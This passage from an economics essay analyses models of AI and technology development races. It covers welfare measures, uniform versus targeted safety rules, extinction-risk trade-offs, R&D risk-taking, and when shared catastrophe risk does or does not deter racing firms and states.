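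This can change when precautions are cheap. With c = 0.2 and no retaliation, firms stay UNSAFE up to a risk of 0.27, well past the point where doing so stops benefiting them, and the same requirement gains 0.03 a round and costs 0.01. A long race alone is therefore not enough reason to forgo a safety rule. The rule does harm when precautions take a large share of income or when firms already retaliate against one another's lapses, so a regulator would need to know whether either condition holds in an industry before exempting it.

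## How the measure of social welfare changes the answer

The innovation zone is the main argument against requiring precautions in every short race, and it depends on how Han and colleagues define welfare. They look for conduct that benefits both developers and "interested users in society", but they calculate the racing firms' average payoff per round. This measure puts a high value on finishing early because it is per round, and it leaves out everyone except the firms. Changing either part of the definition can shrink the innovation zone to almost nothing. The calculations in the next two subsections follow from the model's payoffs but do not appear in the 2020 paper.

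### What an early finish is worth

In the opening example with a 10% risk, careless firms earn more per month than careful ones, but they earn it for eight months instead of twelve. Over the whole race, a careless firm earns an average of €54 million and a careful one €60 million.

In any short race, all-UNSAFE is never better than all-SAFE when welfare is counted per race. Two SAFE firms each collect half the prize, B/2. Two UNSAFE firms earn s times as much per round but for only 1/s as many rounds, so each would also collect B/2 if there were no setbacks. The risk of a setback, p, lowers that to (1 − p)B/2 on average. In the paper's main example, which includes the income and the safety cost, a firm collects 5,100 over the race either way before setbacks, so any risk at all makes SAFE better.

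An average per round is the right measure if firms can start another equally profitable race as soon as they finish one. If the time they save is worth only a fraction k of what it would be worth in that case, the boundary of the innovation zone falls from 1 − 1/s to k(1 − 1/s). At s = 1.5, it falls from 0.33 to 0.17 if the next project is half as profitable, and to zero if the firm has no other project. A company that releases one marketing tool after another may come close to meeting the condition for using the average. The paper, however, describes a race for supremacy in a whole field, which seems closer to a race for a one-time prize.

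Even a one-off prize is worth more if it comes sooner. Economists allow for this with a discount rate, r, the rate at which a payment loses value for each round of waiting. All-UNSAFE is then better when

(1 − p)·e^(−rW/s) > e^(−rW),

which rearranges to

p < 1 − e^(−rW(1 − 1/s)).

For a race of 100 rounds with s = 1.5, the boundary is 3% at a discount rate of 0.1% a round and 28% at 1%. It returns to the original 33% at a rate of about 1.2% a round. In the opening example, the careless firms save four months, so at a discount rate of 5% a year, skipping the precautions is worthwhile only if the risk is below 1.7%. The discount rate would have to be about 32% a year to justify skipping them at a risk of 10%.

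Firms' own conduct changes much less. If they too compare earnings per race, SAFE spreads above a risk of 0.67 instead of 0.78. If finishing early has no value, every short race with a risk below 0.67 is a dilemma, and a rule requiring SAFE conduct in all short races makes none of them worse. Long races are different because firms earn most of their money along the way, so it is natural to average earnings per round.

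### Harm and benefits outside the race

Now keep the average per round, but suppose that each setback also costs outsiders h times a firm's share of the prize. The firms ignore this cost, but society does not. All-UNSAFE is better for society when

s(1 − p − hp) > 1,

or p < (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h). At s = 1.5 the boundary moves as follows.

| Outside harm per setback (h) | All-SAFE gives more welfare above | Width of the dilemma zone |
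|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.75 |

The dilemma zone widens because firms go on playing UNSAFE up to a risk of 0.78 whatever happens to outsiders. (Harm that falls on the rival firms affects their choices too, and needs separate treatment.)

Even a fairly small harm to outsiders can make a uniform rule better than no rule. In the earlier comparison at a speed advantage of 2, requiring SAFE conduct in every short race lost 12.5 a round and gained 5.6. If h = 1, the loss falls to 6.3 and the gain rises to 34.0. The loss and gain already balance at h = 0.2. Once outsiders lose at least as much as the firm does, the uniform rule beats no rule at any speed advantage, provided risks are evenly spread. A perfectly targeted rule would still avoid the loss of 6.3, but a regulator would have to identify much lower risks to apply it.

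Benefits to outsiders weaken the effect of outside harm on the boundary. Customers usually gain more from a product than they pay for it. If each firm serves half of the customers, and those customers lose out when its product fails, their gains raise the value of careful and careless races in the same proportion. The boundary therefore stays at 0.33 when there is no outside harm. But if customers gain nine times as much as the firm, a harm of h = 10 has the same effect as a harm of 1 would without those gains, and the boundary is 0.17 instead of 0.03.

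Customer benefits count for more when one successful firm can serve everyone. If two UNSAFE firms each suffer a setback independently with probability p, both fail with probability p², so customers get nothing only 16% of the time when p is 0.4. If customers together gain as much as the whole prize, the boundary rises from 0.33 to 0.46. A vaccine race might be an example, since one working vaccine may be enough and more people die with every month of delay.

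### Adopting a technology that may be hard to give up

Economists who study dangerous technologies usually measure welfare for society as a whole from the start. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which one firm in each sector decides when to switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Firms win no prize for being first, and private and social interests conflict only because of harm that falls outside the firm.

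The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, though each year without a disaster makes this less likely. If a disaster does happen, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot go back, and the damage they do grows with the technology's capabilities. A sector should therefore adopt once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an initial disaster probability of 20%. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot then abandon it. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%, with a discount rate of 4%. In their example of firms left to themselves, each firm takes account of only the square root of the damage, so a sector that does damage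 worth four times its output acts as if it were two. The paper's formulas give these adoption times:

| Growth of the new technology | Sectors that should have adopted after 40 years | Best date for full adoption | Full adoption by unregulated firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | 78% | year 43 | about year 30 |
| 3.8% a year | 30% | year 59 | about year 40 |

The paper's most surprising result is that the better technology should spread more slowly. Faster growth makes a future disaster larger, and when the distant future is valued so highly, a few years' delay matters little by comparison. This result depends heavily on the assumption that harm grows with capability. When Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) hold the damage fixed in their *Online Appendix*, adoption is much faster, and a higher growth rate speeds it up.

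Acemoglu and Lensman also compare uniform and targeted rules. Taxing each sector's use of the technology at the expected damage its firm ignores produces the best outcome. A single tax for all sectors can do the same only if the sectors that harm society most also expect to lose most themselves. Otherwise it delays adoption without changing the order in which sectors adopt. They give the example of disinformation on social media, which may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A single tax would let such a sector adopt the technology early.

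Their alternative is a regulatory sandbox, in which sectors with low potential damage adopt freely and the rest must wait until a set date. If firms ignore part of the damage, some version of this policy is always better than no regulation. If the most harmful sectors are the most eager to adopt, a sandbox does at least as well as any single tax. In general, combining the two works better than either alone. So a rule that targets sectors can help even in a model where caution is usually right, provided the regulator has some idea which sectors are dangerous.

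Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, disputes the assumption that society learns about harms simply by waiting. If harms come to light only through use, delaying adoption reveals nothing about them. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but may be harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3 in each period. The second period is given 0.9 times the weight of the first. Without any chance to learn, a regulator should allow the technology only if the probability that it is harmful is below 33%. If one period of full use reveals whether it is harmful and the regulator can then withdraw it, the limit rises to 49%.

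The argument is weaker when adoption is irreversible. In Gans's model, the prospect of learning then makes an optimistic regulator more cautious, while a pessimistic one may permit some adoption to learn more. Which assumption fits depends on the harm. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model helps someone make a weapon, but they can hardly reproduce there how years of using AI affect students' motivation, an example close to one Gans gives. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that society might learn from early use, but that early use might also raise the risk. Their sandbox would allow some learning by use, but only about harms that also occur in the less dangerous sectors.

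### Growth against the risk of extinction

When the possible harm is human extinction, society has to weigh lives against income. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Jones made up the risk figures for illustration. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, or six times average yearly consumption per person. Society should keep using AI until that ratio reaches 10, which here is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

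How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Society should then use AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. At γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, the target ratio falls to 5, below today's 6, so society should not use AI at all, whether γ is 1 or 2.

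A second version of Jones's model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk at adoption. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting, assuming that, without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
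| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, so when γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies hardly any more risk than 10% growth does. Longer lives justify more risk because extra years of life do not lose their value as people get richer. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, giving the future more weight through a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not lengthen lives, but raises it from 30.4% to 91% if it does.

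The race model has no such ceiling, so a prize twice as large counts twice as much. That is reasonable for a marketing tool but not for a technology that might transform everyone's income. For prizes on that scale, the innovation zone would be smaller than 1 − 1/s if the benefit is mainly wealth, but it could stay large if the benefit is mainly better health.

Jones's gamble also leaves out the option of making AI safer first, though Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety work lowers the risk. Houlden's extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (2024), adds a choice of how long to pause. An August 2025 correction to the post, made after a coding error was found, reported that pausing is the best choice in some cases. By contrast, Aschenbrenner and Trammell, whose work Jones discusses, suggest that faster growth may reduce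 overall danger by shortening the period when humanity is advanced enough to face high risk but too poor to spend enough on safety.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks how much safety is worth buying. The main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. It also assumes that spending could in principle remove half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Even with no weight on future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year. By comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending to prevent catastrophes, even without special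 concern for the distant future.

These calculations do not justify heavy spending on every risk. Jones repeated the calculation 10 million times with different assumptions, including extinction risks from 0 to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

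## Other reasons a race may take too much or too little risk

Han and colleagues' case for promoting risk-taking depends on long races, where most of the excess caution comes from a setback that the payoff formula omits. Economists have found other reasons why competitors may be too cautious, and several why they may be too bold. But most of their arguments that competitors may be too bold concern technical risk, the chance that a project will fail to work, and do not apply to safety risk, the chance that a project will do harm.

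### Technical risk and safety risk

A new drug may turn out to do nothing, which is a technical failure, or it may injure patients, which is a safety failure. If several firms are looking for the same drug, one firm's technical failure hardly matters to patients as long as another firm succeeds, but that success does not undo the injuries caused by an unsafe drug.

Suppose that ten laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of a breakthrough. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If each has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is also 65%. Adding laboratories makes both a breakthrough and a disaster more likely.

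In the 2020 model, a setback comes from skipping safety precautions but harms only the firm that skipped them, as a technical failure would. The model's case for taking more risk therefore applies better to products that might fail than to products that might hurt people.

### Waiting to learn from a rival

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that each decide whether to launch an AI system now or later. A firm that launches now learns whether its system is safe, and can withdraw it if not. A firm that waits can test its system privately, but the tests may miss a danger. The firms share the market equally if they launch together, but a firm that launches first keeps more than half after its rival enters.

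This can lead to too much or too little risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. In each of two periods, a safe system brings in €100 million if one firm has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs that firm €100 million. With a strong lead, the early firm keeps 90% of the market, each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and tests are perfect. With a weak lead, the early firm keeps 60%, the chance of being unsafe is 60%, and tests catch 80% of unsafe systems. Identical systems are either both safe or both unsafe. The table gives a firm's average earnings over the two periods, in millions of euros.

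| Own choice | Rival's choice | Strong lead, unrelated systems | Strong lead, identical systems | Weak lead, identical systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | 34.9 | 22.5 | 9.2 |
| Launch | Wait | 33.0 | 30.5 | 4.0 |
| Wait | Launch | 26.8 | 4.5 | 16.0 |
| Launch | Launch | 29.9 | 17.5 | 10.0 |

When the lead is strong, the firms do best if both wait, because perfect tests reveal everything that an early launch would. But if their systems are identical, each firm earns more by launching early whether or not its rival does, so both launch too early, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If the systems are unrelated, a firm wants to launch early only if its rival does, so the firms face a coordination game. Choi and colleagues attribute an early launch in this case to the fear of missing out.

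With perfect tests and equal weight on both periods, launching early is best whatever the rival does if

m(k − 1/2) > λL − (1 − λ).

Here m is the chance that both systems are safe, k is the early firm's share of the later market, λ is the chance that a system is unsafe, and L is the loss from an unsafe system divided by the profit from a safe one. The left side is a firm's gain from getting ahead, and the right side is its expected loss from launching in the first period. If the gain is smaller than the loss but more than half of it, the firms face the coordination game, because two firms that launch together split the loss. In the example, the loss is €10 million, and the gain is €8.1 million if the systems are unrelated and €18 million if they are identical. Similarity raises the gain because a head start has value only if the rival's system is also safe and competes in the later market.

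When the lead is weak, the firms have the opposite problem. They would earn slightly more if both launched, but each prefers to wait and see how the other's launch goes. Similarity matters here too, because one launch reveals whether both systems are safe. Firms do seem to learn from each other this way. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti cite evidence that drug companies are more likely to drop a project after a rival with similar technology leaves the race, even though they then face less competition.

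If the systems are identical and the two periods are equally important, the paper's thresholds imply that firms may launch too early when their tests catch more than 1/√(2k) of unsafe systems, where k is the share of the market the early firm keeps. They may hold back too much when the tests catch less. This cutoff is 75% when the early firm keeps 90% of the market, and 91% when it keeps 60%. Better testing can therefore take firms from holding back too much to launching too early, because it makes waiting better for the firms as a group while each still wants to be first.

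The shortage of launches is a weak reason to encourage them. The firms in the example give up only €0.8 million each by both waiting, and that comparison counts only their profits. If customers gain nothing beyond those profits, waiting becomes better for society once an accident costs outsiders more than about €4 million, on top of the €100 million it costs the firms. Sharing test results would do far more good than launching early. When the firms test separately and both systems are unsafe, there is a 36% chance that at least one firm misses the danger and launches. There is only a 4% chance that both tests miss it, so firms that pooled their results and waited would earn €18.8 million each.

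Choi and colleagues also identify a reason for too much caution that is unrelated to rivals. A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes may be too cautious because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a safe system is worth as much to customers as to the firm, and an unsafe one causes harm equal to three times the firm's profit from a safe one. A firm that pays for all the harm will launch only if the chance of the system being unsafe is below 25%, but a launch benefits society as long as that chance is below 40%. The two limits match if the firm pays for half the harm. This is an argument for accepting more safety risk, but only where firms already pay for most of the damage. For catastrophes, where firms could never pay for that much of the damage, Choi and colleagues favour delay, unless the later period counts for considerably more than the first. They suggest weakening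 the first-mover advantage, for example by supporting AI models that anyone can download, or regulating directly on the basis of risk.

### Which research projects firms choose

In the 1980s economists asked whether a winner-take-all prize leads firms to choose the wrong research projects. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) starts from the observation that society needs only the best result, no matter which firm produces it, while each firm wants to be the one that does. The paper concludes that competing projects tend to be too similar and, in many cases, too risky.

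Laboratories may choose approaches that are too alike because most of the benefit of being different goes to their rivals. Suppose two laboratories compete for a prize of €100 million, which they split if both succeed. The popular approach has a 40% chance of working, and if both use it, they succeed or fail together. If one switched to an unrelated approach with a 20% chance, the chance that somebody solves the problem would rise from 40% to 52%. But the average earnings of the laboratory that switched would fall from €20 million to €16 million, while its rival's would rise from €20 million to €36 million because the rival would be more likely to win alone.

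Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, find instead that neither firms nor society cares about similarity as such. The example suggests how both findings can hold. If the unusual approach also had a 40% chance of success, the laboratory that switched would earn €32 million, and its interests would match society's. The two conflict only when the unusual approach is worse or more expensive, and Dasgupta and Maskin assume that unusual projects cost more. Letina (2016), in *The road not taken*, finds that a merger reduces both the variety of approaches and duplication, and that more intense competition increases variety.

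The results on risk conflict more sharply. In Dasgupta and Maskin's example, a firm's rival will produce a result of quality between 4 and 5, with every value equally likely. The firm can choose the same project or a gamble with results spread evenly between 3 and 6. The table adds a second gamble, a long shot, and a version in which the prize is fixed. Every project has an average quality of 4.5, and the gains are relative to choosing the same project as the rival.

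| Firm's project | Society's gain | Firm's gain if the prize equals the winner's quality | Firm's gain if the prize is fixed at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly between 3 and 6 | +0.22 | +0.28 | 0 |
| 90% chance of 4, 10% chance of 9 | +0.28 | −1.43 | −1.80 |

Society gains from both gambles because it can fall back on the rival's result. If the prize equals the quality of the winning result, the firm values the even gamble more than society does, because 0.06 of the firm's gain comes at the rival's expense. The firm would accept an extra cost of 0.25 to take this gamble, which would leave society worse off. But it would refuse the long shot, which is better for society, because the firm would lose the race nine times out of ten. Dasgupta and Maskin's result requires that very good outcomes not be too rare, and the long shot does not meet that condition.

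Whether firms take too much or too little risk therefore depends on the shape of the gamble. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee also find this, and add that it depends on how much the firms dislike risk. In *Is the market biased against risky R&D?* (1986), de Meza and Klette consider patent races in which an invention is as likely to come a given time before its expected date as after it. They find that competition in these races never leads to too little risk, and may lead to too much if there are few competitors.

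The last column of the table shows that the prize also matters. If a better result earns the winner nothing extra, the firm gains nothing from either gamble, though society still does. *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios* (Cabral, 1994) finds that competition produces too little risk because firms and society gain different amounts from research. *Why Entrepreneurs Choose Risky R&D Projects* (Färnstrand Damsgaard, Norbäck and colleagues, 2017) also concludes that entrepreneurs' projects are risky, but not risky enough. Academic science may have a similar problem. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2023) argues that it is hard to reward scientists for both effort and boldness when nobody can observe either directly.

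So there is a reasonable case that some races need more technical risk. A government could encourage it by funding unusual projects or paying more for large advances, without relaxing any safety rule. Safety risk would quickly reverse this result. A third of the even gamble's results fall below 4. If these were harmful products that the firm launched anyway, society would be worse off if each did more than 0.67 of damage, about a seventh of the value of a typical winning result.

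### Leaders and laggards

How much risk a firm takes also depends on whether it is winning. *R&D Competition when Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader of a race chooses a safe technology and the laggard chooses a risky one, because the laggard has nothing to lose. "Safe" here means predictable, not harmless. *Go for broke or play it safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2007) reaches a similar result for patient competitors whose choices affect the uncertainty of their progress but not its average speed.

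Suppose the leader will finish a product in 12 months, and the laggard needs 18 months using ordinary methods. The laggard could try a method with a 25% chance of finishing in nine months and a 75% chance of never working. It will take this gamble because it would otherwise certainly lose. The leader will not take a similar gamble, because doing so would cut its own chance of winning from 75% to 25%. Society gains because it has a 25% chance of getting the product three months sooner, and otherwise still gets it from the leader in 12 months.

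The laggard would be just as willing to gamble if success took eleven and a half months, although society would then gain only two weeks. It may also gamble when society needs it as a backup. If the leader's project has a 20% chance of failing, the laggard can win 20% of the time by working carefully and 25% of the time by gambling. Working carefully would guarantee that someone eventually produces the product, while gambling leaves a 15% chance that nobody does. A laggard's gamble is therefore most useful to society when the leader is reliable and the possible improvement is large.

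Leaders sometimes take risks. In Liu (2023), *Hail Mary Pass*, the laggard uses the risky method however poor the odds, until it falls so far behind that it gives up. If the risky method is somewhat faster on average, the leader also uses it when the laggard is close to quitting, to drive the laggard out. Anderson and Cabral give a condition under which both firms gamble while neither is far ahead, so one soon becomes dominant. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) finds that when there are more than two competitors, all of them start with as much risk as possible.

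None of this makes it useful for a laggard to skip safety tests. If the nine-month method had a 75% chance of causing an accident instead of failing harmlessly, the leader's product would still arrive after 12 months but would not undo the damage. The laggard would have the same reason to gamble unless it had to pay for the accident. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, people also became more willing to choose UNSAFE when they fell behind.

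Competitors that are close together can be more dangerous than one that is far behind. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* models states racing to build a military technology that could cause a disaster for all of them. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they discover they are close. A safety rule aimed only at laggards would not cover close races.

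## Setbacks that hit rivals or everyone

In the basic 2020 model, a setback hurts only the firm that skipped the precautions. But one firm's accident may also make its competitors lose customers or public trust, and some researchers fear that an accident with advanced AI could end human life. Han and colleagues tested a mild shared setback and report that their results hold. They hold largely because a firm in the test can lose only what it has earned in the race. If a disaster can destroy more than that, the case for a safety rule depends on whether a firm that holds back makes the disaster less likely.

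### When a rival shares the loss

In the test, a SAFE firm loses a fraction g of its payoff if its UNSAFE rival suffers a setback, so on average it keeps 1 − pg of that payoff. At g = 0 the setback affects only the UNSAFE firm, and at g = 1 both firms lose their entire payoff.

The risk level above which an all-SAFE population gives more welfare than an all-UNSAFE one cannot change, because SAFE firms never meet UNSAFE rivals in either population.

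Firms' behavior in short races hardly changes either, because a SAFE firm that loses the race earns little that a setback could take away. In the main example it earns 1.8 a round, so even at g = 1 the risk threshold above which SAFE spreads rises only from 0.768 to 0.774.

Long races change more. With no detection, a conditionally safe firm earns 1 against a SAFE rival and 2(1 − pg) against an UNSAFE one. An UNSAFE firm earns 4(1 − p) from the same two rivals, so conditional safety spreads when

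p > 0.5/(2 − g).

| Fraction lost by the SAFE firm (g) | Conditionally safe spreads above | Always SAFE spreads above | All-SAFE gives more welfare above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

At g = 1 the dilemma zone disappears, and Han and colleagues conclude that shared risk reduces the need for regulation in long races. But this result mostly makes up for the payoff formula's omission of the setback risk a conditionally safe firm takes on when it copies an UNSAFE rival. At g = 1 the rival's setback lowers the firm's payoff by exactly as much as its own would have, so the boundary is at 0.50, where it would have been if the formula had included that risk.

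Sharing the loss makes matters worse for firms that are always SAFE. Their boundary moves from 0.64 to 0.74, further from the welfare boundary, so without retaliation firms would stay UNSAFE over a wider range of risks where being UNSAFE hurts them. This happens because the extension lowers payoffs only for firms that meet an UNSAFE rival while trying to be safe. It can only make firms less careful, which doesn't help unless they were too careful to begin with.

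The extension also leaves out shared setbacks between two UNSAFE firms, where they would matter most. Each firm is hurt only by its own setback. If setbacks were independent and fully shared, each firm would keep its earnings only when neither failed, with probability (1 − p)². In a short race with s = 1.5, all-SAFE would then give more welfare than all-UNSAFE at risks above 0.18 instead of 0.33, and SAFE would spread at risks above 0.71 instead of 0.78. The innovation zone would shrink by almost half and the dilemma zone would grow. The 2020 results are therefore robust to UNSAFE firms' setbacks hurting SAFE firms, but not to their hurting other UNSAFE firms.

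### Why a larger catastrophe may deter nobody

A catastrophe could harm the loser of a race by far more than 1.8 a round. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even so large a loss will not make competitors careful if it falls equally on everyone, because it then does not affect any competitor's decision.

Suppose two firms can each deploy a powerful AI system at a cost of I. The system is safe with probability q, and a safe system is worth V to whoever deploys first and nothing to the other firm. An unsafe one causes a disaster that costs each firm D. A firm that expects its rival to deploy if it does not will go first when

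qV − (1 − q)D − I > −(1 − q)D.

The disaster appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves V > I/q.

Suppose, as an invented example, that deploying a system costs €10 billion, the chance of safety is 80%, and a disaster costs each firm €100 billion. A firm will then deploy any system worth more than €12.5 billion. If the system is worth €30 billion, the firm expects to lose €6 billion by deploying it and €20 billion by letting its rival do so. Neither firm would lose anything if both held back. If the disaster were ten times as costly, the expected losses would be €186 billion and €200 billion, so going first would still be better by €14 billion.

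Tan calls the range in which firms deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". With the smaller disaster, it runs from €12.5 billion to €37.5 billion, above which deploying would be worthwhile for a firm with no rival. With the larger disaster, it extends to €262.5 billion. If both firms' losses are counted, deployment is worthwhile only above €62.5 billion with the smaller disaster and €512.5 billion with the larger. A higher *chance* of disaster does restrain the firms a little, since an unsafe system earns nothing. If q, the chance that the system is safe, fell to 50%, they would wait until the system was worth €20 billion.

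The cancellation requires both firms' systems to be equally safe. If a firm thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%, going first lowers the chance of disaster, and the value at which it deploys falls from €12.5 billion to €6.25 billion. A larger potential disaster then makes it deploy even sooner. By the same formula, a firm that thinks its own system is more dangerous has a reason to wait. Tan notes that leaders of several AI companies have justified racing by pointing to their rivals' weaker safety standards.

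Tan therefore expects little from a "warning shot", a limited accident that alerts everyone to the danger, unless it leads governments to change the payoffs. They could make the firm whose system causes the disaster pay an extra 2D, which is €200 billion in the example. This would raise the deployment threshold to €62.5 billion, the right level for the two firms together. Tan concedes that no firm could post collateral on that scale for a global catastrophe. Tan also proposes that a firm forfeit its collateral whenever it deploys without a safety certificate, even if no disaster follows. Collateral of €40 billion would then have the same effect as the €200 billion penalty, because a firm that deployed without a certificate would be certain to lose it. Guaranteeing the loser 40% of the prize would also have this effect.

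### When holding back lowers the danger

Tan's result depends on the rival deploying even if the other side holds back. Tan points out that in a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that does not strike first can expect peace to continue, so the prospect of a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every economically relevant field. In their model, two states each choose to race towards it or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The paper concludes that pausing serves a state's own interest if the catastrophe would be severe enough.

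A simplified version of this game shows the source of the disagreement with Tan. Suppose the two states are equally capable and the prize is worth 1. A state that races alone wins the prize unless there is a catastrophe. If both race or neither does, each has an even chance of winning. The risk of catastrophe is 15% whether one state races or both do.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Catastrophe costs 1 | Catastrophe costs 5 |
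|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Pause | Race | −0.150 | −0.750 |
| Race | Pause | 0.700 | 0.100 |
| Race | Race | 0.275 | −0.325 |

If its rival races, a state gains 0.425 by racing too, however large the loss from a catastrophe. This is Tan's cancellation. If its rival pauses, the state gains by racing only if the loss from a catastrophe is less than 2.33 times the prize. Above that threshold, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. A large shared loss can therefore deter a state from starting a race but not from joining one. Tan makes the same distinction and argues that the AI race has already started.

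Joining a race may also add to the danger. If each racing state carries an independent 15% risk of catastrophe, two racing states create a combined risk of 28%. Pausing is then better, even if the rival races, when the harm from a catastrophe is more than 2.83 times the value of the prize. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that both states pause without trusting each other when the harm is great enough. When the harm is smaller, a leading state may pause while a weaker one races to overtake it. A joint pause is easier when the winner gains a smaller advantage or when there is moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

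A model in which firms choose only once between racing and pausing leaves out how rivals respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed v, and the firms' top speed is 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face a hazard, a chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. When a firm develops at top speed, its own profit grows at rate α and its rival's shrinks at rate β.

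The paper compares two plans. Firms that race always develop at top speed. Firms that follow the pacing plan advance together no faster than safety once they are level with it. Which plan is an equilibrium depends on the hazard:

- Below (1 − v)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between (1 − v)(α − β) and (1 − v)α, both plans are equilibria.
- Above (1 − v)α, the pacing plan is an equilibrium and racing is not.

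The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth both firms get if both race. When the hazard is below it, the firms find racing worth the danger. The upper cutoff is the growth one firm gives up by slowing down alone. It is higher because that firm still suffers from its rival's progress.

In the paper's example, α = 2, β = 1 and v = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, two firms that start level with safety each earn 0.400 by pacing and 0.345 by racing, relative to their initial rate of profit. But a firm with a small lead earns only 0.340 if it slows down while its rival is determined to race. A safety rule could move both firms to the better outcome, and neither would then want to leave it.

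Higher danger produces restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model because a leader that slows to the pace of safety removes the hazard until its rival catches up, and the rival then has its own profits to protect. In Tan's model, the rival deploys immediately, and there is no later stage at which restraint could bring a benefit. Tan also makes the disaster more harmful, while Fudenberg and Koh make it more likely.

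This difference affects which races a rule should target. If Tan's assumptions fit, no disaster is large enough to make firms careful, and the most destructive races need a rule most. If Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions fit, a rule helps most at intermediate hazards, and high hazards can restrain firms without one. Low hazards still do harm in their model, because firms that race forever eventually suffer a disaster. The firms accept this because they give distant profits little weight. Harm outside the race would strengthen the case for slowing these firms down.

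Even at high hazards, firms may not hold back. If they are already far ahead of safety, waiting for it to catch up isn't worthwhile and they race on, so a rule would have to come early. Secrecy can also prevent restraint. Suppose that the hazard in the example is always 0.9 when a firm is ahead of safety, and that firms see each other's progress only when a system is deployed. By the paper's formula, pacing then fails if progress stays hidden for more than about 0.61 units of time, long enough for a race to have a 42% chance of ending in disaster. Above the upper cutoff, pacing remains possible however long progress stays hidden.

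In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show that firms also need to trust each other. In their model, the danger comes only from developing the technology further, so it ends when both firms stop, and stopping is permanent. If each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be a type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make an early stop harder to sustain, because each firm prefers to see its rival stop before stopping itself.

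### How much a common rule could gain

Gan estimates how much difference a rule might make in a scenario where three AI laboratories share the risk of catastrophe. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory uses 5% of its computing power for safety, chooses how much to use for making its models more capable, and serves customers with the rest. Slower development gives safety research more time but also prolongs exposure to each dangerous model.

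Gan compares racing to a common rule that sets the same research share for all three laboratories, chosen to maximise their joint payoff. The other rows in the table each change one part of the scenario. Two of the durations, 37 and 16 months, come from applying the paper's formula.

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of the race | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
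| Racing, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Racing, but each laboratory counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing with 25% of computing power on safety | 75% | 16 months | 53.6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

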